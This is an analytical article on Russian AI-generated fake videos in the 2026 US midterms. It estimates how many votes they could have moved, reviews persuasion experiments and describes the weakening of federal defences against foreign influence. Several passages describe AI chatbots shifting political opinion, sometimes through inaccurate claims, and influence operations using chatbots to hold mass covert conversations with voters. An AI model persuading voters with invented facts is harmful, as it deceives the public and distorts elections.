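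*James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) put Talarico's share of the vote at 60 percent on election night, but that fell to 55.1 percent as counting continued.

The Democrats also gained the seats in Maine, where a fake newscast had attacked Troy Jackson, and in North Carolina, where a Matryoshka clip had attacked Roy Cooper. But Matryoshka attacked candidates in 20 of the 35 Senate races, and many of its targets were bound to win in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere.

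### Why the results don't measure an effect

The effect of the videos on Talarico's vote is the difference between two numbers:

effect = V₁ − V₀

The candidate received 5,447,080 votes. Measuring the videos' effect requires comparing that total with the number he would have received if Storm-1516 had never released them and everything else about the campaign had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that second number, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from a comparison group of similar voters who did not see the videos. Neither the election results nor the experts' judgments include such a group.

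The final polls are a poor substitute because they underestimated other Democrats as well as Talarico, who led them narrowly and then won by 12 points. His larger margin therefore does not show that the fabricated accusation helped him. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared polling averages with early results and found that the averages had understated Democratic support in several important races, by more than nine points in the worst cases. The averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and in South Carolina's Senate race.

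Costas Panagopoulos, a political scientist at Northeastern University, told Stevenson before the election that polls and results can differ because late developments change voters' minds or because the polls are wrong. A last-minute fake is one such development, but a polling error of several points would hide any plausible effect it had.

Other Democrats on the Texas ballot make a somewhat better comparison, because the same people voted on the same day. Talarico's lead was almost twice as large as Johnson's or Goodwin's, and neither of them is a known target of Storm-1516. There are more ordinary explanations for this gap than the videos gaining him votes. Radcliffe reported that Talarico, a seminary student who often quotes Scripture, appealed to some moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton's scandals. Johnson and Goodwin had different opponents.

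The Senate race was also the most expensive in history. Talarico raised more than $146 million, while super PACs backed by Elon Musk spent more than $200 million, mostly supporting Paxton. NPR described Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, so Texans who saw an AI-made attack on him may well have seen one made by Americans. Even a voter who remembered the attack and changed sides because of it might not know who made it.

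The videos may have won Talarico some sympathy. His spokesman presented them as proof that powerful people "can't beat James Talarico with the truth", MPR News reported. If some voters accepted this argument, they could have offset part of any loss among those who believed the accusation. But there are no data on how many people responded either way.

A defeat would have been just as hard to interpret because, as Lindsay warns in his Council on Foreign Relations article, nobody can isolate the effect of one operation. If Talarico had lost by one point, many people would have blamed the videos, but he could easily have lost without them, since Texas had not elected a Democratic senator for 38 years.

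Election totals are also too coarse to reveal a small effect. If the videos had persuaded 10,000 people to vote for Paxton instead of Talarico, Talarico's share would have fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. His margin differed from those of the other two Democrats by about six points for reasons unrelated to Russia.

### A rough estimate for the Talarico video

A simple calculation can show how large the effect might have been, even though it cannot measure it:

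votes moved = displayed views × human share × distinct viewers per view × share who vote in the state × net share who switch

One of the posts accusing Talarico showed about 1.3 million views, according to reporting. The other four values in this table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

| Factor | Value | How it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed views | 1.3 million | Too low as a measure of the whole campaign, since it leaves out copies, other posts and news coverage |
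| Human share | 0.5 | Too high if bots inflated the count; too low if most views came from the influencers' real followers |
| Distinct viewers per view | 0.7 | Too high if many people saw the post repeatedly; too low if nearly everyone saw it once |
| Share who vote in Texas | 0.1 | Probably too high, unless the video reached Texans far more than other people |
| Net share who switch | 0.01 | Too high if few people believed the video; too low if it was unusually persuasive |

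If half of the video's 1.3 million views were human, that is 650,000 views. At 0.7 distinct viewers per view, 455,000 people watched it, of whom 45,500 (10 percent) vote in Texas. If the video led a net 1 percent of those Texas voters to switch from Talarico to Paxton, it would change 455 votes.

The 10 percent share for Texas is probably too high. About 9.9 million people voted in this race, which is less than 4 percent of American adults, and X also has users in other countries. The video would have interested Texans more than most people, but to make the share 10 percent, it would have had to reach those voters at almost three times the rate of other Americans.

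The switching rate is the hardest value to choose. It has to be a net rate, meaning the share of viewers who moved away from Talarico minus the share who moved towards him. It could therefore be zero, or negative if the backlash moved more voters than the accusation did. Some viewers were also committed Republicans who would not have voted for him anyway.

A much more generous assumption is that every displayed view came from a different Texas voter. At the same 1 percent switching rate, the video would then have changed 13,000 votes.

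Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it, while a supporter who stays at home changes it by only one. Under the first estimate, Talarico's margin would have shrunk by 910 votes, or less than 0.1 percent of his actual lead. Under the second, it would have shrunk by 26,000 votes, or about 2 percent. To reverse the result, 598,189 people would have had to switch, which is 46 percent of the viewers even if all 1.3 million views came from different Texas voters.

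The figure of 13,000 is not a strict maximum, since people could also have encountered the accusation in other posts, the news or a chatbot. A calculation that ignores the view count avoids this problem. If everyone who voted in the race had seen the video and a net 1 percent had switched away from Talarico, about 99,000 votes would have moved, reducing his lead by about 198,000, or a sixth. To erase the lead, Storm-1516 would have needed a net 6 percent of all voters in the race to switch. The conclusion that the video did not decide the race is therefore fairly secure, even if every assumption about bots and repeat viewers is wrong.

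Brown's margin was smaller. If the video about him had also moved 13,000 votes to his opponent, it would have cut his lead by about a tenth. About 125,000 voters would have had to switch to defeat him.

A few hundred votes can matter in a closer contest, such as the Minnesota House race with its 324-vote gap. But 455 votes spread evenly across Texas would be only about 12 in each of the state's 38 congressional districts. To change hundreds of votes in one district, an operation would need to reach far more of its residents than a national post on X normally does. A video about a local candidate might reach that many if local groups shared it, and its audience could still be small enough for national researchers to miss.

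### What a proper measurement would need

Researchers first need to know who saw the video. X can tell which accounts loaded a post and roughly where many of their users were. Outside researchers would need access to these records, with protection for users' privacy and some way to exclude bots. They would also have to count people who saw copies or heard the accusation elsewhere. Asking voters whether they remember the video is less reliable, because people forget what they have scrolled past and may confuse one attack with another.

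Researchers also need to know whether and how those people voted. Public records show who voted, so researchers can study whether an operation affected turnout. But the ballot is secret, so they have to use surveys to find out whom people chose.

Researchers also need a good comparison group. People who saw the Talarico video probably followed politics more closely than those who didn't, and many followed accounts that were already hostile to Democrats, so the two groups would have voted differently even without the video. Random assignment solves this problem because chance decides who sees the message, but it would be unethical to spread a fabricated accusation among voters during an election. Researchers would have to look for accidents with a similar effect, such as a technical fault that hid the post from some users but not from others like them.

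One such comparison, though a poor one, is between Texans who voted on 19 October, the first day of early voting, and those who voted later. The first group could not have been influenced by a video that appeared the next day. But people who vote on the first day are usually surer of their choice than those who wait, so the two groups would differ even without the video.

Even with good records, the study would need to be very large. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups and want to detect a one-point difference in support for Talarico. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

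n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the share who support him, about 0.5, and d is the difference, 0.01. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual standards of a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives 39,200 people in each group. In the first estimate above, only 45,500 Texas voters saw the video, so the researchers would have to interview 86 percent of them.

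Surveying the same people before and after the video appeared would reduce the number of people needed, because most voters never change their minds. If their first answers had a correlation of 0.9 with their final votes, each group would need only about 7,400 people. But the survey would have to start before anyone knew the video was coming.

An operation's effect on what people talk about is easier to measure than its effect on votes. Linvill and Warren measured this for Storm-1516 in a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which they discussed in an interview for Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). They and their colleagues tracked 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his family. Each story contained a distinctive word, such as "Cartier" or "yacht",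 that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelensky.

The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained a story's distinctive word. That share was close to zero before a story appeared and averaged about 8 percent in the week after. Posts debunking a story would normally contain the same word, so the 8 percent measures attention rather than belief. The stories were also well documented and may have spread further than the operation's usual releases.

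This before-and-after comparison works because almost nothing except the invented story would make people suddenly mention Zelensky and Cartier together. Voting intentions change for many reasons at once, so they have no comparably clean baseline. But researchers could use the method to measure how much of the conversation about Talarico in the week after 20 October concerned the fabricated accusation. That would be a better measure of the video's reach than the view count on a single post.

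## Why would the operations have moved so few votes?

The number of votes an operation moves depends on how many voters it reaches and on its persuasion effect, which is how much seeing a message changes a person's attitude or vote. Research on earlier elections suggests that both are usually small. Foreign clips also competed with billions of dollars' worth of American advertising, although this explains less than one might expect.

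### A small audience that had already made up its mind

The most detailed evidence about who sees Russian posts comes from 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 1,496 Americans with the contents of their Twitter feeds. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in April 2016, in late October and again after the election, when it asked whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's own lists to identify those from foreign influence campaigns.

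An estimated 63 percent of American Twitter users, or about 32 million people, had at least one Russian post in their feeds during the eight months before the 2016 election, but most of them had very few. One percent of the survey's respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian posts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent.

Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of them would have voted for Trump anyway. They had rarely chosen to follow a Russian account; by election day, 75 to 80 percent of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people followed.

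Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not detectably move towards Trump's positions on eight issues, such as tariffs on China and the border wall, or become more likely to vote for him. The estimated change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as lifelong loyalty to a party. Unlike an experiment, it can't rule out the influence of other things that changed during the campaign and could have affected both what people saw and how they voted.

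The researchers also knew only which posts could have appeared in a feed, not which ones people read. The 15 or so most exposed respondents would each have had more than 30,000 Russian posts in their feeds over eight months, well over 100 a day, and can't have read them all. Because so few people account for most of the exposure, the results are weak evidence of how the same material would affect undecided voters. The study also covers only Twitter posts and leaves out any effect of shared images and videos, which limits comparison with 2026.

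Other research on the same Russian accounts is mixed. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, cite one study in which every 25,000 additional retweets of the Internet Research Agency predicted a one percent increase in Trump's polling. They also cite a late 2017 survey that found little evidence of changed attitudes among people who had interacted with the accounts. The polling result is weak evidence of persuasion, because a good week for Trump could have raised both his support and retweets of posts favouring him.

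The 2026 operations probably also reached a small and mostly partisan audience. Bots supplied many of the views on Matryoshka's clips, and the influencers who spread the Talarico videos had previously promoted Storm-1516 stories to their followers. Those followers had probably already decided between Talarico and Paxton. However, X now recommends many posts from accounts that users don't follow, so a video can spread further beyond an account's followers than it could in 2016.

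### Voters are hard to move just before a general election

Some undecided voters must have seen the videos. Experiments on ordinary political advertising give an idea of how they might have responded.

For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 real ads on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a national sample of Americans to watch either one or two campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked how they would vote and what they thought of the candidates. On average, an ad moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points in the direction its makers wanted, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. It moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in 20 shifting by one point.

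The researchers found little sign that the small averages hid large effects on particular people. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to persuade than party supporters. A later note, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, corrects eight errors in the article without changing its conclusions.

These experiments probably overstate what one ad does outside a survey, because the participants had agreed to watch it and answered questions straight afterwards. Field experiments avoid this problem by having real campaigns contact some voters and not others, and measuring support later. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier studies and added nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election had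 an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.29 to 0.55). That would be about one vote changed for every 800 people contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

Campaigns had larger effects under other conditions. In votes on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, the average effect was 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). The estimate for party primaries was 4.5 points, but it is very uncertain. Contact more than two months before a general election moved opinion by about 2 points when researchers measured the effect immediately, with a wide margin of error. Studies that measured again later found no remaining effect.

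Kalla and Broockman attribute this pattern to what voters already know. By the last weeks of a general election, most people have heard the main arguments, remembered what they care about and returned to their usual party. The Talarico videos appeared two weeks before election day, which left his campaign little time to respond, but voters are also hardest to persuade that late in a race.

Most of the field experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, and there was less evidence about online ads. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later ran a randomised experiment on digital ads, measuring Democratic vote share by precinct. The ads received more than 1.1 million impressions, close to the 1.3 million views displayed on one Talarico post, and had a very small effect on vote share.

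This research may not apply to Storm-1516, because a fabricated accusation is new to everyone, while ordinary ads mostly repeat what voters have heard before. People who believe that a candidate has committed a serious crime may react much more strongly than they would to another ad about taxes. Kalla and Broockman's argument does not cover the effects of candidates' qualities or of media coverage. They also found exceptions, including an experiment in which mail moved votes by 3.9 points after a campaign had surveyed individual voters to find those it could persuade.

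A fabricated scandal could therefore have a larger effect than the 0.13-point average. But viewers first had to believe the accusation, and the accounts that spread it gave them little reason to. Storm-1516 also had no known way to direct the video at persuadable Texans. Campaigns can improve their odds by testing ads before paying to show them widely. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, an analysis of 617 ads tested on more than 500,000 people, found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the ads were. Nothing in the timing of the Russian releases suggests similar testing.

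### Why did chatbots do better in experiments?

Two large studies from 2025 seem to contradict the idea that people are hard to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinion an average of 9.4 points towards the position they were told to defend, and 15.2 points among people who disagreed at the start.

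The models were most persuasive when they presented a lot of facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to concentrate on information made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, while tailoring the conversation to the person added less than one point. The most persuasive versions also made more inaccurate claims, but telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. This suggests that the amount of apparent evidence matters more than whether the model is allowed to make it up.

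*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts that at about four times the effect of a typical political ad. Voting intentions shifted less. The share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. David Rand, one of the researchers, called the American shift "not a huge effect" in Scientific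 American.

| Study | What participants received | What researchers measured | Average effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | Campaign contact within two months of a general election | Candidate choice | 0.13 |
| Coppock, Hill and Vavreck | A campaign ad | Vote intention, US | 0.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | A conversation about a presidential candidate | Vote intention, US | 1.4 to 2.1 |
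| Hackenburg and colleagues | A 200-word text written by AI | Opinion on an issue, UK | About 7 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation about an issue | Opinion on an issue, UK | 9.4 |

The studies used different methods, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Still, the table shows that conversation explains only part of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a short text by the same model, so the text alone moved opinion by about 7 points. That is ten times the effect of a campaign ad on vote intentions, although both are one-way messages. The subject is probably the more important difference. Many people have no firm view on a particular policy and can change their answer without consequence, but most Americans had known for months or years what they thought of Trump.

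The results from other countries fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues also compared people who had talked with chatbots supporting opposing candidates. In the United States, the two groups differed by 2 to 3 points in their intention to vote for a candidate, compared with 6 to 10 points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

Not every study has found that conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial American issues, in which neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study's finding that conversation helps deserves more weight, at least for opinions on issues, because that study was much larger and directly compared conversation with one-way messages.

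### From a paid conversation to a clip in a feed

Someone who comes across a Matryoshka clip on X is in a different position from a participant in these experiments. The British participants were paid volunteers who spent an average of nine minutes in conversation. The clip lasts a minute at most, and the viewer can scroll past it after two seconds. It contains a single claim, and a viewer who wants evidence or has a doubt can't get a reply. In the Canadian experiment, the chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his support by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 when it was instructed not to.

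As Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, participants in the candidate experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in real politics. The warning may have reduced the effect by putting people on their guard, but they may also have been easier to persuade because they trusted a chatbot in a university study more than they would an anonymous stranger on X.

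Foreign operators could use conversation themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and notes reports that covert influence operations already hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. The Iranian network that Meta removed from Instagram in March had befriended Americans before raising politics. That approach used to need a person for every few conversations. A chatbot could hold thousands at once and give each person facts, real or invented, on any subject that came up.

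The main difficulty would then be finding people willing to talk. If conversations changed votes at about the American rate, a net 2 for every 100 people, an operation would need 500,000 conversations with voters in a single state to change 10,000 votes there. It would need more if the effect faded as it did in the first British experiment, where 36 to 42 percent of the original change remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. An operator might get around this by joining existing arguments in replies or group chats. None of the known Russian videos in the midterms depended on such conversations, so experience in 2026 is a poor guide to how well they would work.

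### Foreign clips in a crowded campaign

American campaigns produced far more political material than the foreign operations did, including much of the AI-generated material. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks spending on election ads, had counted 164 ads made at least partly with AI, at a cost of about $80 million (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026). By late October, the count had reached 220 ads and more than $137 million (eNCA, *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms*, 2026). Republican candidates and groups sponsored 81 percent of the ads and Democrats 12 percent. The project thought its count was almost certainly too low, because it is often hard to tell whether an ad's makers used AI.

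Even these AI ads accounted for only about 1.4 percent of spending on campaign ads. In October, the media-tracking firm AdImpact estimated the total at more than $10 billion.

Only 27 percent of the AI ads were labeled as such. Some were hard to mistake for reality. In one from Paxton's campaign, an AI-made Talarico appeared to rewrite the Book of Genesis, using remarks he had actually made, and a notice about AI appeared 20 seconds in. But the Senate Leadership Fund, which works to elect Republican senators, ran an ad with an invented scene of Senator Jon Ossoff at a beauty salon and no disclosure.

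The Wesleyan figures measure how much sponsors spent, not whether the ads worked. New York University's Center on Tech Policy judged in October that such material was probably better at mobilising voters or raising money than at changing people's choice of candidate. That is an expert opinion, not an experimental result. In a survey by the AAPC Foundation, 73 percent of respondents called it unacceptable for campaigns to use AI-generated images or video in ads, which might mean the ads put some people off. But voters often say they dislike attack ads too, and Coppock and colleagues found those about as effective as other ads.

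The experiments on conventional ads are still a reasonable guide, because effects varied so little with an ad's tone or sponsor. But they didn't include AI-generated scenes, and an unlabelled fake could mislead people in a way an ordinary ad doesn't. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a candidate.

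The crowded campaign matters mainly because foreign material made up so little of what people saw. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, respondents in Eady and colleagues' study had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Public reporting on the 2026 operations gives no comparable figures, but the known Russian releases were few next to the output of American campaigns, and anyone who spent a minute on one got only a tiny part of their political information from it.

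Party loyalty is a better explanation of why voters resist persuasion than the number of messages they see, and it would have protected them in a quiet campaign as well. The evidence that the foreign clips failed because of all the other advertising, and would have worked in a quieter year, is poor. If heavy advertising made each new message less effective, ads should have worked less well in battleground states, where people see many more of them, but Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference. Canvassing near a general election also had no average effect, even though most of the voters in those experiments had received no other persuasive visit. Advertising could still move people in competitive primaries and ballot campaigns.

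### Could a small effect still matter?

Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one additional ad, and they don't conclude that advertising is useless. A campaign shows its ads many times, and if the effects add up, their combined effect could decide a close election. A foreign operation could benefit in the same way if people saw its material repeatedly.

The 2016 Twitter study does not rule out an effect larger than Trump's margins in the closest states he won. Eady and colleagues compared their estimate with his margin of 0.77 percentage points in Wisconsin, which they described as his closest win. But according to Kim and colleagues, he won Michigan by only 0.27 points and Pennsylvania by 0.72. The top of the Twitter study's interval, 0.78 points, exceeds all three margins. The best estimate is still close to zero, and slightly in Clinton's favour, but in an election that close,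 failing to detect an effect does not show that it was too small to matter.

In 2026 the objection applies only to individual contests, such as the Minnesota House race decided by 324 votes. Reversing that result would have required 163 of the winner's voters to switch to the runner-up. At Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of one vote per 800 people, an operation would have had to reach about 130,000 of the district's voters, or about 28,500 at the optimistic rate of one in 175. Either number is large for one district, but a foreign government seeking influence at low cost would still do better there than in a Texas Senate race.

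An operation can also affect an election through turnout, by discouraging a Democrat from voting rather than persuading that person to vote Republican.

The main evidence that online ads can keep people from voting comes from Kim and colleagues, who studied Facebook ads in 2016. About 13,500 volunteers installed software that recorded the ads they saw during the six weeks before the election. The researchers identified ads that told people to boycott the election, gave false information about voting, promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate from within that candidate's own side. All the ads came from groups that had not reported their campaign activities to the federal authorities, and some came from Russia's Internet Research Agency. The researchers then used official records to check which volunteers had voted.

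Of the people who had seen at least one such ad, 65.89 percent voted, compared with 67.75 percent of similar people who had seen none, a difference of 1.86 points. The researchers weighted the unexposed volunteers to match the exposed ones on 35 characteristics, including race, income, party and past voting. The ads had disproportionately reached non-white voters in battleground states' majority-minority counties. Among these voters the difference was about 17 points, although this estimate is imprecise because the numbers were small.

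This study has advantages over the Twitter research. It recorded the ads shown on people's screens instead of inferring exposure from the accounts they followed, and it used voting records instead of people's own reports. Kim and colleagues also argue that averages across the population can hide effects on the groups an advertiser targets.

But the evidence that the ads reduced turnout is weaker than the 17-point figure suggests. Facebook's advertisers chose whom to target, perhaps partly because those people were already less likely to vote, and weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured. The difference in turnout was no longer statistically significant when they compared the exposed group with people who had seen only other political ads, or with people who had seen no political ads. A 17-point drop would also be remarkably large for a few online ads, so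 unmeasured differences between the groups probably explain at least part of it.

Kim and colleagues convert the average difference into about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is 1.86 percent of roughly 250 million people, so the figure would be right only if nearly every US adult had seen one of the ads. The figure also covers every undisclosed sponsor the researchers found, so it can't serve as an estimate of what Russia achieved.

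The chatbot experiments give less support to the idea that persuasion discourages opponents from voting. Lin and colleagues found that Americans who talked with a chatbot supporting their own candidate became 2 to 3 points more likely to say they would vote, while talking with the other side's chatbot had no detectable effect. Most participants had already said they were certain to vote, which left little room for an increase but plenty for a fall.

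For the midterms, the objection is more serious when it concerns turnout, because Matryoshka's celebrity clips resembled one of the 2016 ad categories, in which supposed Democrats told other Democrats that they could no longer support the party. But somebody had paid Facebook to show the 2016 ads to selected people, while the 2026 clips were ordinary posts on X that drew little human response, so a disappointed Democrat in Michigan was much less likely to see one.

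## Did anyone stop the operations?

Defences probably explain little of the weak effect. The federal government did less in public against foreign influence operations in 2026 than it had in 2024. Researchers and journalists exposed the main Russian videos quickly, but probably after the videos had received most of their displayed views.

### What the government had in 2024

The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress created in 2022, coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence. During the 2024 campaign, officials regularly briefed the public on Russian and other operations and warned of deepfakes about Kamala Harris, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats*. The Brennan Center has described how an FBI task force investigated foreign deception and shared information with state officials and social media companies.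 The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave states classified briefings and helped them protect their election systems.

The government also attacked the operators directly. CNN (2026) reported that Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force, planned to knock out servers used by a Russian company targeting American voters. One source said this slowed the Russians down, although they kept producing material until election day. Prosecutors charged two RT employees that year in a case over secret Russian funding. The money had reached prominent right-leaning American influencers, according to Jessica Brandt's Council on Foreign Relations article on chatbots.

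### What closed in 2025 and 2026

The first closure came in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, when Congress failed to extend funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, according to Lawfare. In early February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the FBI task force, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration cuts teams that fight foreign election interference*. Within days, NPR (2025) reported that CISA staff who worked on foreign disinformation were on leave, along with ten regional election security advisers. In April, the State Department lost a smaller office with duties similar to the Global Engagement Center's, according to Defense One's *Shuttering of State office leaves US largely defenseless against foreign influence warfare* (2025).

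On 20 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was dismantling the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Many of its duties went to two other parts of her office, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). The public learned only in May 2026 that the office had chosen people to lead its work on election threats.

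Landers (2026) reported in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce by August 2026. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency normally set up a joint election security group months before a vote. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both, told senators he did not know whether one existed yet but said the two organizations were prepared to form it "as required", according to KVIA.

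### The argument over free speech

The administration argued that the FBI task force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center were curtailing free speech, Drozdiak reported. Gabbard's office, ODNI, objected particularly to coordination with social media companies, saying it raised constitutional concerns. A company may treat a tip from a security agency as an order, and the government can then suppress lawful speech without having to defend the decision in court. Republicans who supported closing the centre said its work had suppressed conservatives.

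Critics reply that officials mostly passed on information. DiResta helped run a partnership of researchers that monitored the 2020 election, and she writes that the Global Engagement Center sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them. None of the tips asked for anyone to be censored, so they are hard to describe as orders. But DiResta is defending her own work, and 15 tips from one office can't show how the FBI or CISA behaved. Just Security adds that the Foreign Malign Influence Center had clearly said Iran wanted to undermine Trump's candidacy, so its warnings did not serve only Democrats.

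The free-speech argument is much stronger against private contact between officials and platforms than against public warnings or election security. Officials who publicly warn that a video is Russian are not asking a company to remove anything, and protecting a voter database has little to do with speech. In late August, Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, praised exposure and "counterspeech" as the preferred response to propaganda. The administration could have kept the public warnings while ending the private contacts.

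### Lost contact with states and companies

In mid-October, sources told Nextgov that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). Both states and companies said they were getting less federal help than before. At the same time, AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread.

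State officials had been complaining for months. Three told NOTUS that CISA had stopped providing election-focused cybersecurity support, according to *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. On 10 August, 85 days before the vote, CISA held a security call with state officials. Nissenbaum, reporting on what seems to have been the same call, described such calls as rare and wrote that Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, "unloaded on the agency".

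The states also had their own reasons to keep their distance from the federal government. OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) reported that the administration had sued states for private voter registration data and tried to get access to voting machines and ballots. Some officials therefore saw the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, as a possible threat.

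Others were less worried. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, had begun working with a local university on the kind of vulnerability assessments CISA used to provide, according to *State officials say the Trump administration has been absent on election security*. ODNI spokesperson Olivia Coleman told Defense One (2026) that the agency's briefings were "on par" with those of earlier election years. That may be true of classified briefings, but the public ones had largely stopped.

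Most of the help that states lost was for protecting voting systems, such as advisers who checked county networks, and it could not have stopped videos on X. Losing it would have mattered a great deal if someone had attacked a voter database, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

### Did any agency name Russia?

No federal agency appears to have publicly named Russia as the source of the videos before the vote. The evidence is Shalev's search on the eve of the election, which found no such statement. One commentator could miss a minor statement but would be less likely to miss a public warning, since agencies issue those to be noticed.

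The agencies did know about Russian activity. On 18 September The New York Times reported on intelligence assessments of new Russian operations that used AI-generated disinformation, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms*. A month later, Senator Warner and Representative Himes described their classified briefing. In 2024 intelligence officials had told voters about such operations themselves, but in 2026 voters heard about them from unnamed sources and from two Democrats, whom many Republicans had little reason to trust.

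### The people who exposed the videos

Researchers and journalists did most of the public work against the operations. *The Russians Are Here* (Shalev, 2026) reported both the impersonated man's denial and Graphika's attribution two days after the first Talarico post. Neither the denial nor the attribution needed government help. Talarico's campaign and the Maine television station also issued denials.

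But outside researchers can't do everything an intelligence agency or a prosecutor can. They showed that the influencers who spread the Talarico video had promoted earlier Storm-1516 stories. Finding out whether anyone had paid those influencers would require bank records or private messages. Prosecutors pursued that kind of evidence in 2024, but there is no public sign that they did so over the 2026 videos.

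Researchers also had less data than before. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of networks that platforms had removed, often using data the platforms supplied. Twitter released its data on the 2022 midterms the day before Elon Musk bought the company. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the arrangements companies used to share information on such networks. The observatory found 81 China-linked accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them. The observatory later closed under political pressure, according to DiResta, who worked there.

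Some research is still possible. Patrick Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that the Clemson study of stories about Zelensky relied mainly on counts of posts containing certain words, which are easier to obtain than the posts themselves. Counts can show that a story is spreading, but researchers usually need the posts to identify the accounts behind it.

### What X removed

On 27 August, X made its largest disclosure of the campaign, about some 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about data centres. The disclosure was unrelated to the Russian videos. X implied that it had suspended all the accounts but did not clearly say how many. It published some examples but did not list all the accounts or name an operator.

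Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* noted that those examples included illustrations from OpenAI's June report, which is the best outside evidence for the Chinese connection. But this evidence covers only the data-centre posts, and outsiders can't check who ran the other 199,800 accounts.

DiResta found it remarkable that nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement. But X may have acted long before it said anything. TNW reported that the January posts Darren Linvill found came from accounts that X suspended after only two or three posts each. Linvill thought X had probably stopped them before they could gain a following. His archive contains only suspended accounts, so we can't tell from it whether others in the network lasted longer.

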